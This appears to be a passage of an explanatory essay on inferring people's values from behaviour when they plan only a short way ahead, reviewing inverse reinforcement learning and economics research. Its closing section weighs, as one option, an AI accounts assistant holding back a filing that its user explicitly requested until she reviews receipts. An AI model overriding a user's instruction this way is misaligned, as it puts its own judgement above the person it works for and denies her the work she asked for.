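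The first mistake happens only if the buyer leaves out most of the later benefit. If they had counted even half of the later months, they would have bought the durable pair. This may be partly why limited foresight changed the inferred values so little in Kim and colleagues' study, where the planners also estimated later rewards.

The same problem arises when people overlook things for other reasons. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who have known rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding cones and parked cars. A learner that assumes full attention has to explain their driving another way, so the researchers let it add a reward for driving over ice.

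### Simulated people who look a few steps ahead

Chan and colleagues measured the harm with simulated people, because researchers can't choose a real person's biases or look up their true values. In one example, a simulated person on a grid heads for the nearer of two rewards because they plan only four steps ahead and the other reward is farther away than that. A learner that assumes noisy-rational choice with full foresight infers that the nearer reward can't be much worse than the other.

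The researchers compared learners on 20 small random problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and on a simulated driving task. When people had a systematic bias, a learner that assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour. The score was log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the shoe example, a learner that ignored the purchase would score 0.69, while the one that assumed two years of foresight would score 5.7.

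In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a learner that treated a sharp cut-off as a steep discount, or the reverse. So if a learner knows that someone is short-sighted, even a rough guess at how short-sighted they are can help.

When the learner knew the horizon exactly, short-sighted drivers could teach it more than far-sighted ones. Drivers had one of four sets of values, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time:

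| Steps the driver looked ahead | Log loss | Roughly, belief in the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their values, so watching them taught the learner almost nothing about those values. Drivers who looked three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared enough about speed to leave the road and overtake.

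Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This would help the robot infer a value only if the short-sighted choice depends on that value. A learner that knows the shoe buyer looks only six months ahead still can't infer from the purchase how much the buyer values dry feet.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner could try to work out how people plan instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The researchers gave each learner 8,000 demonstrations, had it infer the rewards, and measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by following its inferences. These are the results for people who looked only a short way ahead:

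| How the learner modelled the person | Short-sighted | Short-sighted, with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Assumed noisy-rational choice | 77.0% | 90.8% |
| Learned how they plan from tasks with known rewards | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| Learned how they plan, starting from near-perfect planning | 82.6% | 91.9% |

Learning how people plan helped when those people also made random mistakes, but otherwise did no better than assuming they planned perfectly. All four learners used a neural network to imitate planning, which introduced errors. A learner that instead used an exact calculation and assumed full foresight reached 98.1% for a person who planned perfectly and 87.5% for a short-sighted one. Replacing the exact calculation with a network lowered the 98.1% to around 87%, about the same drop as wrongly assuming full foresight.

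The drop from 98.1% to 87.5% probably overstates the harm from assuming the wrong horizon. A person who never notices a distant reward gives little evidence of how much they value it, so even a learner that assumed the right horizon would miss some of what they value.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. The paper describes a student who starts writing a month before a deadline, underestimates the work at two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that wrongly attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

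### Inferring values from the state of a room

A learner may not see any actions at all. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, considered a robot that enters a room where a person, Alice, has been living. An unbroken vase in a busy part of the room suggests that she wanted to keep it intact. The robot considers every history that could have left the room as it is:

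$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here *s*₀ is the room as the robot finds it, θ is a candidate set of values, and τ runs over histories of *T* steps that end in *s*₀. Shah and colleagues call *T* Alice's planning horizon, but their model also uses it for how long she has been acting.

An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it the longer she has been there. Suppose someone who didn't care would have a 5% chance of breaking it at each step. If the robot begins with even odds that Alice cares, finding the vase intact after ten steps raises its belief to 63%, and finding it intact after 100 steps raises it to 99%.

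In small grid environments, Shah and colleagues varied the *T* that the robot assumed. When *T* was too short, the robot stayed uncertain, because one or two actions could have served many goals. When it was too long, the robot still correctly inferred what to avoid, such as breaking vases, but became worse at inferring what Alice wanted done. In one environment she had picked two apples. A robot that assumed she had been there for 100 steps inferred that she didn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more. This resembles the mistake about the shoe buyer, because the robot inferred that Alice didn't want to do something she had no time to do.

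Even with the wrong *T*, the robot did about as well as one that only followed its stated instructions. These tests don't show that overestimating *T* is the safer mistake, because Alice did want the vase intact. If she hadn't cared, a robot that overestimated her time in the room would have become too confident that she did. Shah and colleagues also warn that people make long, layered plans, and that a robot that sees only part of one might infer bad rewards. They don't know how serious this problem would be.

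### How errors in the model carry over

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a formula for their proportional limit on errors in the inferred reward. If θ\* is the true set of values and θ̃ is the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

*D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of it. The constant *c* comes from the main condition, *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least *c* as the values change. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further.

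For short-sightedness, they model a person with discount γ\* and a learner that assumes γ̃. With |*A*| actions and a maximum reward of *R*<sub>max</sub>, the bound is

$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1 - \tilde\gamma)(1 - \gamma^*)}$$

This guarantee is weak in practice. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows *D* to be as high as 500. In Hong and colleagues' grid test, the squared error in the reward could not exceed 4, so *c* would have to be above 250 for the guarantee to rule anything out.

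The condition also excludes the shoe buyer. Their choice doesn't vary with the value of dry feet, so there is no curve and *c* would be zero. Even someone who discounts steeply gives later benefits a little weight, but the shoe buyer never considers them. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case in which a wrong horizon does the most damage.

The grid test had a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and patches of lava. 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. As the simulated person's discount became steeper, they settled for the stopping place more often, and the learner's estimate of the goal's value became less accurate. This error grew less than proportionally with *D*, so a small mistake about the discount didn't lead to a disastrous mistake about values.

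Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people steering a simulated spacecraft onto a landing pad. The inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to what people did. But people mostly crashed because they misjudged gravity, so the result supports using better models of people in general, not inferring horizons in particular.

### When a shorter horizon works better

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a horizon shorter than the person's true one often works better, although all of the above suggests that a learner should assume the true one.

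If the learner assumes a long horizon, a reward almost anywhere on a map could explain why someone stepped left. A few demonstrations then fit many reward functions, and the learner may overfit by choosing one that matches those demonstrations but fails everywhere else. Assuming a shorter horizon leaves fewer explanations, because only nearby rewards have much effect on each step.

Xu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound. Let γ₀ be the person's true discount and γ̂ the one the learner uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy loses no more than this, compared with the person's, from any starting point:

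$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

*N* is the number of demonstrated choices, |*S*| is the number of states, and |Π<sub>γ̂</sub>| is the number of policies that could be best under discount γ̂. The first term is the loss from inferring rewards from limited data. It rises with γ̂ because looking further ahead compounds errors in the reward and increases the number of policies that could be best. The second term is the loss from giving later rewards too little weight, and it disappears when γ̂ equals γ₀.

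The numbers from one of their tasks show how loose the bound is. It has 100 squares, a maximum reward of 1, and γ₀ = 0.99, so no policy can lose more than 100 points. Take 100 demonstrated choices and δ = 0.05, and assume, very generously, that only one policy is possible at any discount:

| Learner's discount | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 99 | 99.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 98 | 99.5 |
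| 0.9 | 37 | 90 | 127 |
| 0.99 | 3,717 | 0 | 3,717 |

The lowest value at any discount is about 99.3, barely below the maximum possible loss. Even with 10,000 demonstrated choices, it is about 93.

The proof also has a gap, because the appendix derives √(*N*/2) where the theorem has √(1/2*N*), and the appendix version would make the first term grow with more data. That version follows from the inequality that Xu and colleagues use, because they let each demonstration change the result by the same amount however many demonstrations there are. The claim that longer horizons allow more policies also depends on fixing in advance which action is immediately best in each state. If the learner could choose the rewards freely, it could explain any behaviour without assuming foresight.

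The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues generated ten environments for each of four kinds of task. Two kinds had a few goals on a grid, and two had rewards that depended on coloured objects. They tested two standard IRL methods, one with a true discount of 0.99 and the other with a true horizon of 20 steps, and counted the states in which the learner's policy chose a different action from the expert's.

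In all four tasks, the best horizon was shorter than the true one at every amount of data. With very few demonstrations, the learner did best with a fairly long horizon, which let it generalize to unfamiliar squares. The best horizon fell sharply as more data came in, then gradually rose again.

A learner can choose the horizon by cross-validation. In the version that used discounts, Xu and colleagues held out a fifth of the demonstrations, inferred rewards from the rest with each of 20 discounts, and kept the discount that best predicted the held-out choices. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than using the true discount.

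Two features of the design favoured short horizons. All 20 discounts were below the true one, so cross-validation could never pick a longer horizon. For the method with a 20-step horizon, the researchers also generated new demonstrations to match each horizon while keeping the total number of demonstrated states the same. With 100 states, a five-step learner received 20 short walks from random starting points, while a 20-step learner received only five longer ones. The greater variety of starting points may explain some of the short horizon's advantage.

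### The person's horizon and the learner's

These findings are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, who simulated short-sighted people and a learner that assumed they were far-sighted. Xu and colleagues simulated a far-sighted expert and found that the learner did better when it assumed the expert was less far-sighted. The horizon that works best for a learner can differ from the one that best describes the person, because it also depends on how much data the learner has.

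A short horizon chosen by cross-validation is therefore poor evidence that someone is short-sighted. The expert's discount was 0.99 throughout, yet the learner's best discount changed with the number of demonstrations and stayed below 0.99 even when there were many. A helper that treated that discount as a measure of foresight might warn a careful planner about consequences they had already considered.

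The two groups also measured success differently. Chan and colleagues mainly checked how accurately the learner inferred the rewards, whereas Xu and colleagues counted wrong actions on the map where the demonstrations took place. A learner can act correctly on that map even if it has inferred the wrong rewards. For example, the learner that assigned value to driving east made mistakes only when the delivery van's destination moved.

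A program that only has to predict the buyer's next pair of shoes can use whichever horizon predicts best, but to decide whether to pay the cobbler, it has to use the buyer's actual horizon or at least account for uncertainty about it.

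## When a short horizon and different values cannot be told apart

Ana and Ben both refuse to give up 1 point now for a benefit that would arrive two steps later. Ana would value the benefit at 3 points, but she looks only one step ahead and never considers it. Ben considers it and values it at 0.5 points. A learner that sees only these refusals, however many, cannot tell which of them would value the benefit at more than 1 point.

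This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. Unlike errors caused by having too few demonstrations, this problem doesn't shrink as more come in.

Random mistakes help only a little in telling a short horizon from different values. If both people choose by softmax with β = 3, Ana pays by accident 5% of the time and Ben 18%, because Ben sees some good in paying. But someone who sees the benefit and thinks it worthless would pay exactly as often as Ana.

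Changing the situation helps much more. If the benefit arrives after one step instead of two, Ana pays, because she now sees a gain of 2 points, while Ben still refuses. But a person who values the benefit at 3 and halves it for each step of delay would also refuse at two steps and pay at one. To distinguish this person from Ana, the learner would need another variation, such as a larger benefit.

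Each of these comparisons assumes that the benefit is worth the same whenever it arrives. Suppose the benefit is an umbrella, and rain will fall at the next step and then stop. Someone with perfect foresight would pay for an umbrella that arrives in time for the rain and refuse one that arrives afterward, as Ana does.

### When the learner knows nothing about planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that knows what a person would do in every situation. The learner makes no assumptions about the person's *planner*, which is whatever turns their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Ana's behaviour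 would therefore be consistent with her valuing the benefit at 3, 0.5 or −100.

If the learner knew that Ana planned perfectly, it could resolve most of the ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments. If it doesn't know how she plans, new environments may not help, because some planner could produce whatever she does there too. The possible harm is large, because whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

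Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found three explanations that are always among the simplest:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |
| Whatever they do, as they do it | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
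| Anything except what they do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The middle row describes the shortest possible planning depth, so a learner that favors simple explanations could infer that the buyer of cheap shoes doesn't plan ahead at all and loves buying cheap shoes. It would predict every purchase correctly, but it would also keep choosing shoes that leak for the buyer.

An explanation that reverses both the person's true values and their planning also fits the behavior. A person who wants dry feet and plans reasonably well behaves exactly like one who wants wet feet and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The program for the reversed explanation is hardly longer than the program for the true one.

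Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation would be much longer than the ones in the table, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the realistic explanation is only as simple as the others, so a preference for simplicity still won't single it out.

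They answer several objections in an appendix. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because acting out habits takes no longer than producing the behaviour any other way. Limiting the complexity of the values or the planner separately doesn't help either, because each explanation in the table has either trivial values or a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but a combination that used one explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

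Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a learner infer the rest.

They also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice matches Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect her decision process could tell which by seeing whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided they knew what each part of the process represented. Records of where people look and how long they take to decide, which researchers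 have used to check models of planning depth, might give a little of this information.

The result is much weaker once the learner assumes anything substantial about planning. If the learner assumes that Ana pursues her values over some number of steps, that rules out the explanations based on pure habit and on reversed values. Ruling out the explanation in the middle row also requires assuming that she cares about the benefit itself and not about the act of paying or refusing. Both assumptions are sensible, but no amount of watching Ana would prove them.

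### Three ways to be inconsistent

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied a learner in a far better position. It knows how the person plans and exactly how much weight they give to each delay, so only the values are unknown. The weight *d*(*t*) on a reward *t* steps away can follow any pattern that starts at 1, including these three:

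| Discount function | Weight after *t* steps |
|---|---|
| Exponential | γ<sup>*t*</sup> |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + *kt*) |
| Bounded planning | 1 up to step *n*, then 0 |

Bounded planning treats planning depth as a discount function, so Ana has *n* = 1. Behavioural research generally finds that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting, which most IRL methods assume.

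Only exponential discounting guarantees that people never change their minds just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate show what can happen otherwise with a gym membership. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the results one step later is worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. With hyperbolic discounting and *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth joining for:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = +1$$

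When the new member arrives to exercise, the same plan looks worse than going home:

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of people by how they handle this. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise. A *naive* person chooses whichever plan looks best at each moment and expects to follow it, so they join and then go home. A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would act alike.

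A learner that confuses these types can get the values wrong even if it knows the discount function. Suppose it knows all the costs but not how much the person would enjoy the results:

| Value of the results | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 27 | Doesn't join | Doesn't join | Doesn't join |
| 27 to 32 | Joins and exercises | Joins, then goes home | Doesn't join |
| Above 32 | Joins and exercises | Joins and exercises | Joins and exercises |

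The sophisticated person in the example values the results at 30 but doesn't join. A learner that assumes this person is resolute will conclude that they value the results at less than 27. Skalse and Abate leave open which type describes people best.

### When the learner knows the discount function

Suppose the learner observes two gym members, Cara and Dan, who have already paid. Its model correctly assumes that both give half weight to outcomes one step later and that both choose by softmax with β = 1.

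| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Going home | 0 | −15 |
| Exercising | −16 | −16 |
| Results, one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Advantage of exercising, with results at half weight | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of exercising, with results at full weight | +14 | −1 |

Cara would benefit a lot from exercise. Dan gets nothing from it, but dislikes going home almost as much as exercising. Both exercise 27% of the time, however long the learner observes them. A helper that gave later results full weight should encourage Cara to exercise and send Dan home, but the learner's observations can't show which person is which.

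As with the value of red when both mushrooms were red, anything that adds equally to every option drops out of the softmax formula. Skalse and Abate prove that for naive and sophisticated people, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

$$Q_2(s, a) = Q_1(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted value of taking action *a* in state *s*, under one reward function or the other, and Φ(*s*) is any number that depends only on the state. At the gym, Φ is 15, because both of Dan's options are worth 15 points less than Cara's. Because *Q* includes the person's discounting, two reward functions that match under one discount function can fail to match under another.

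Two of their theorems describe how general the problem is. Both assume that people choose by softmax, with any β, and that the environment always ends within a fixed number of steps. They apply to resolute, naive and sophisticated people, and compare the person's discount function with a second one that someone wants to use when acting on the learned values.

If the two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to occur, then by Theorem 8 there is an environment in which the learner can't infer enough about the person's values to act correctly under the second discount function. In that environment, whatever the person's true values are, some other set of values would produce the same behaviour from that person but different behaviour under the second discount function.

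Under Theorem 9, the same thing happens in almost every environment, provided the two discount functions give different weights to the next step. The environment only needs one place, other than the end, that the person is more or less likely to reach depending on their actions.

The proof adds to the person's values a bonus for arriving at that place and a larger penalty one step later. If they give half weight to the next step, a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 2 cancel out, so the addition never affects what they do. For someone who gives the next step a weight of 0.9, the same addition is worth −0.8, which can change their choice. Skalse and Abate put the bonus at the first place that a choice can influence, so the addition can't affect any earlier decision.

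Planning depths of 3 and 10 show the difference between the theorems. Both give full weight to the next step, so a loan that cancels out for one also cancels out for the other, and Theorem 9 doesn't apply. But a reward four steps away counts fully at depth 10 and not at all at depth 3, so Theorem 8 applies in any problem with at least five states.

For example, suppose a person can leave a building now or walk down a long corridor with a prize four steps away. Someone with a depth of 3 makes the same choice whether the prize is worth 5 points or 500. A learner that knows their depth knows why it can't infer the prize's value, but still can't infer it. (The printed proof divides by the weight the person gives to the prize, which doesn't work when that weight is zero. The conclusion holds anyway, because changing the prize has no effect on what this person does.)

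In the reverse case, adding 5 points to both the prize and the value of leaving wouldn't change the behaviour of a planner with a depth of 10, because it takes both increases into account. A planner with a depth of 3 would take only the increase for leaving into account, so it might leave when it would otherwise have stayed.

The theorems do not account for how plausible the other set of values is. Few people dislike going home as much as Dan does, so a learner given this fact would guess Cara's values. But the learner cannot get this fact from Cara's behaviour at the gym, and using it would make the learner guess wrongly about Dan.

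### The same problem in economics

Economists found a similar limit decades earlier. Without further restrictions, data on choices can't identify the discount factor, which is the weight γ in exponential discounting. Economists use *dynamic discrete choice models* to infer what people value from a series of decisions, such as when to retire or when to replace a machine, and these models usually lead to the same softmax formula. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) traces the basic result to a 1994 lemma by John Rust.

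*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that to infer people's values from their choices, an economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the value of one reference option now and in the future. For any such set of assumptions, exactly one set of values for the other options fits the data. A model of people who ignore the future can therefore always fit as well as a model of people who plan, as Charles Manski had pointed out in 1993. For example, a gym member who never thinks about results and finds exercise slightly unpleasant, at −1, would also exercise 27% of the time.

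Economists often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. To estimate it instead, they need an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some option has the same immediate value in two situations that differ in what will happen later. Any difference in behaviour must then come from how people weigh the future. Moving Ana's benefit one step nearer worked this way because the cost of paying stayed the same.

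Abbring and Daljord take one example from drug insurance in the United States. Patients paid a quarter of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A given medicine presumably has the same immediate benefit for a patient whether that total is $1,000 or $2,400. A patient who ignores the future will buy it equally readily at either point, while one who looks ahead may start to cut back before having to pay the full cost.

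Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction generally narrows the discount factor only to a finite number of possible values, once values very close to 1 are excluded. Many economists had believed that it was enough to determine the discount factor. In one of the paper's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data perfectly. A small response to a future change can mean that the change is big and people care little about the future, or that the change is small and they care a lot. The size of the change is uncertain because it depends on how much people care about everything that follows.

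Magnac and Thesmar had found a restriction that does give a single answer, but it requires the difference in value between two particular sequences of choices, including their later consequences, to be the same in two situations. Abbring and Daljord argue that this requirement is hard to interpret or check. They also argue that applied studies often cite the result to support the simpler kind of restriction, which it doesn't cover.

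The simpler kind does give a single answer in some problems:

- **Fresh starts.** In a well-known study, Rust modelled when Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet, replaced the engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement doesn't depend on what came before. If running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which is questionable in this case, his choices can reveal a single discount factor.
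- **A known last period.** With no future left, choices in the last period depend only on immediate values. If those values were the same one period earlier, any change in behaviour between the two periods shows how much people cared about what was still to come.

Both methods still require that present choices affect future payoffs. If a firm can enter and leave a market at no cost, it can do whatever is most profitable each year, and its choices contain no evidence about its patience.

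An exclusion restriction can also be false. Sometimes the economist can tell, because no discount factor fits the data. In other cases one does fit, and the economist gets a wrong answer without knowing it.

Economists can also assume a particular formula for people's values. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed that this can identify the discount factor without an exclusion restriction, but it also requires knowing the distribution of the random influences on choice. According to Abbring and Daljord, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits again if economists assume almost nothing about that distribution. Applied studies often combine an exclusion restriction with an assumed formula, and the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that it is then unclear how much each contributes.

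People like the gym members are harder still, because their impatience has more than one part. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) considers sophisticated people who discount everything after the present by one factor, and again by a second factor for each step of delay. Two exclusion restrictions narrow the possible pairs of factors to a finite number. In simulations, the researchers could estimate the product of the two factors precisely but not each factor separately, because both affect behaviour in nearly the same way.

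They suggest looking for more direct evidence of a change of mind, such as people choosing to restrict their own options. Suppose the gym offered new members a contract with a penalty of 2 points for going home without exercising. The sophisticated person would sign it, because exercising at −1 would then beat going home at −2, and the whole plan, judged at the start, is worth +1. Someone who got nothing from exercise would have no reason to sign, so a signature is evidence both that the person values the results and that they expect to be tempted. A refusal is less informative, because the naive person would also refuse, wrongly expecting to exercise anyway, and so would the resolute person, who will exercise without the contract.

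### What can break the tie

The most general remedy is to observe people in varied environments, as long as the learner can assume that their values stay the same and knows roughly how they plan. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining information from several environments reduces ambiguity about rewards. For example, if the gym's results took two steps to arrive instead of one, Cara would exercise only 0.2% of the time, while Dan would still exercise 27% of the time. A learner could also assume that several people share one reward function, as Yao and colleagues did.

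People who never look more than one step ahead will never act on a benefit that always takes at least two steps to arrive. In that case a learner needs evidence other than their choices to tell whether they value the benefit, and the most obvious source is what they say.

The two kinds of evidence depend on values in different ways. If a benefit is worth *v* and arrives after *t* steps, a person who makes no mistakes pays 1 point for it only when

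$$d(t)\, v > 1$$

The choice depends on the product of the weight and the value. Ana's weight on the second step is zero, so her refusal is compatible with any value of *v*. A description such as "I'd really love that" is about *v* alone. Suppose a learner thinks a person is equally likely to value the benefit at 3 or at 0.5, and expects people to say this 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Hearing it raises the learner's probability that the value is 3 from 50% to 90%, while watching Ana refuse would have left it at 50%.

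Descriptions and actions are most useful together. Once the learner knows that Ana values the benefit at 3, her refusal at two steps shows that she gives that delay a weight below one third, and her payment at one step shows a weight above one third. The learner then knows something about both her values and her horizon, but not whether she overlooked the later benefit or saw it and didn't care about anything so far off.

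A description can also fail in ways that an action can't. "It's only worth half a point to me" could mean that the benefit would be worth half a point on arrival, or that it would be worth 3 and the speaker has already discounted it for the wait. The shoe buyer could say "wet feet are miserable", which would help a learner a great deal, or "expensive shoes are a waste of money", which would only restate the short-sighted decision. People don't describe what hasn't occurred to them, so a learner shouldn't assume from silence about the second winter that the buyer doesn't mind it.

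Speech is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to it. Any set of descriptions could have come from a person who always says the opposite of what they want, so a learner has to assume that people aren't like that. The assumption is reasonable. In the mushroom experiment, people's descriptions were almost always true, but they were describing values the researchers had given them. It is harder for people to describe their own values, especially when these concern a benefit they have never thought about.

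If a buyer hasn't mentioned such a benefit, a learner can ask about it directly, for example "How much would you pay to have dry feet next winter?" But the question makes the buyer think about next winter, perhaps for the first time. The answer is then evidence about what they value once they have thought about it, but it doesn't show how far ahead they would have looked on their own.

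## Whether a short horizon should be corrected or respected

Mira runs a market stall, and an AI assistant keeps her accounts. One evening it needs an hour of her time to go through sixty purchases and note what each one was for. She tells it, "Skip the receipts, just file the summary." That saves her an hour today, but next month's tax return will need those notes, and piecing them together from suppliers will take her a week. Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred that she was thinking only about this evening. It could then do any of the following:

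- Keep the request within its scope, by filing the summary tonight and bringing up the receipts again next month.
- Carry her values to a longer horizon. She dislikes paperwork, and skipping the notes means forty hours of it instead of one, so the assistant holds back the summary until she has gone through the list.
- Act on her own horizon, by filing the summary and not mentioning the tax return.
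- Tell her about the week and ask whether she still wants to skip the notes.

Keeping the request within its scope is compatible with all the other approaches. It prevents one remark made while tired from becoming a permanent rule, but the assistant still has to decide what to do about tonight's receipts.

Asking Mira takes a minute and could save her 39 hours, but that comparison treats an hour next month as equal to an hour tonight, and she may not agree. Even after hearing about the week, she may still say "skip them", and then the assistant has to choose between her horizon and a longer one.

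### The case for correcting it

The simplest argument for correction is that Mira never thought about the week. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) quotes the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants and that some wants "never come to mind at all". If Mira never considered the week, her request contains no judgement about it for the assistant to respect.

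The size of the loss makes this likely. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler that Frederick and colleagues describe, the median person wanted $20 in a month to give up $15 now, so money a month away counted for three quarters as much as money now. To skip the notes knowingly, Mira would have to value an hour next month at less than a fortieth of an hour now. People may not discount hours the way they discount money, but ordinary impatience can hardly explain a gap that large. Either she overlooked the week or she knows something the assistant doesn't, such as that her accountant will write the notes.

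People can also see a consequence coming and give in anyway. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for this. It watches simulated people walk across a small grid to find somewhere to eat. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. The walkers choose by softmax, and the value of an action *a* that is *d* steps away is

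$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

Here *U* is the reward, *k* sets how steeply the walker discounts, and *a′* is what the walker expects to do next. Like the gym members, walkers can be naive or sophisticated. Only the sophisticated ones reset *d* to zero when they predict their later choices.

Suppose *k* is 1. Donuts give 10 points on arrival and −6 a step later, while a vegetarian café gives 4 and then 10, so the café is better in total, by 14 points to 4. From home, the café is six steps away and has a discounted value of 1.8, while a donut shop on the way is four steps away and has a value of 1.0. But at the donut shop's door, donuts are worth 7 and the café only 3.8, so a naive walker sets out for the café and eats donuts instead. A sophisticated walker avoids the shop by taking an eight-step route to the café, which is still worth 1.4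 from home at that distance, more than the donuts.

The learner uses the routes to infer the walker's rewards, discounting, type and any false beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop has closed. In one test, a walker ate donuts on two trips out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café. A learner that didn't allow for inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as random error.

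Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error is about 14 points (the paper gives 7), so the result is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that many people weren't simply counting meals. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker favour the café rated temptation as the best explanation for a stop at the donut shop. Other participants, who hadn't seen this history and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested a false belief or an ordinary preference.

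These experiments can't show that the learner recovers what a real person wants, because the walkers were invented and the learner's inferences were judged against people's guesses. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard. Their learner also treats the undiscounted rewards as the walker's preferences, which makes the discount a bias by definition. An assistant could accept all the learner's inferences about the rewards and *k* and still not know whether to apply *k* when choosing lunch.

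Better evidence that people endorse the longer view comes from those who restrict themselves, as the sophisticated gym member would by signing a contract. Frederick and colleagues describe a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which executive students at MIT had to write three papers and would lose 1% for each day late. Some could set their own deadlines, and many of them chose earlier dates even though they could have put all three at the end of the semester. This supports giving people the kind of correction they have asked for, but it is much weaker support for correcting someone like Mira, who hasn't asked.

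### The case for respecting it

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines a man called Proximus, who will often choose a much worse pain later over a mild one soon. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret this, so telling him about the consequences would change nothing. If a helper should correct Proximus, it must be because caring less about the more distant future is itself a mistake.

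Parfit thinks the best argument that it is a mistake to care less about later pain is that a pain is no less painful for being further off. He replies that people who believe in pursuing their own interests can't use this argument, because they give their own pain more weight than other people's, which is no less painful. Since they accept that it can matter whose pain it is, they need another reason to deny that it can matter when the pain comes.

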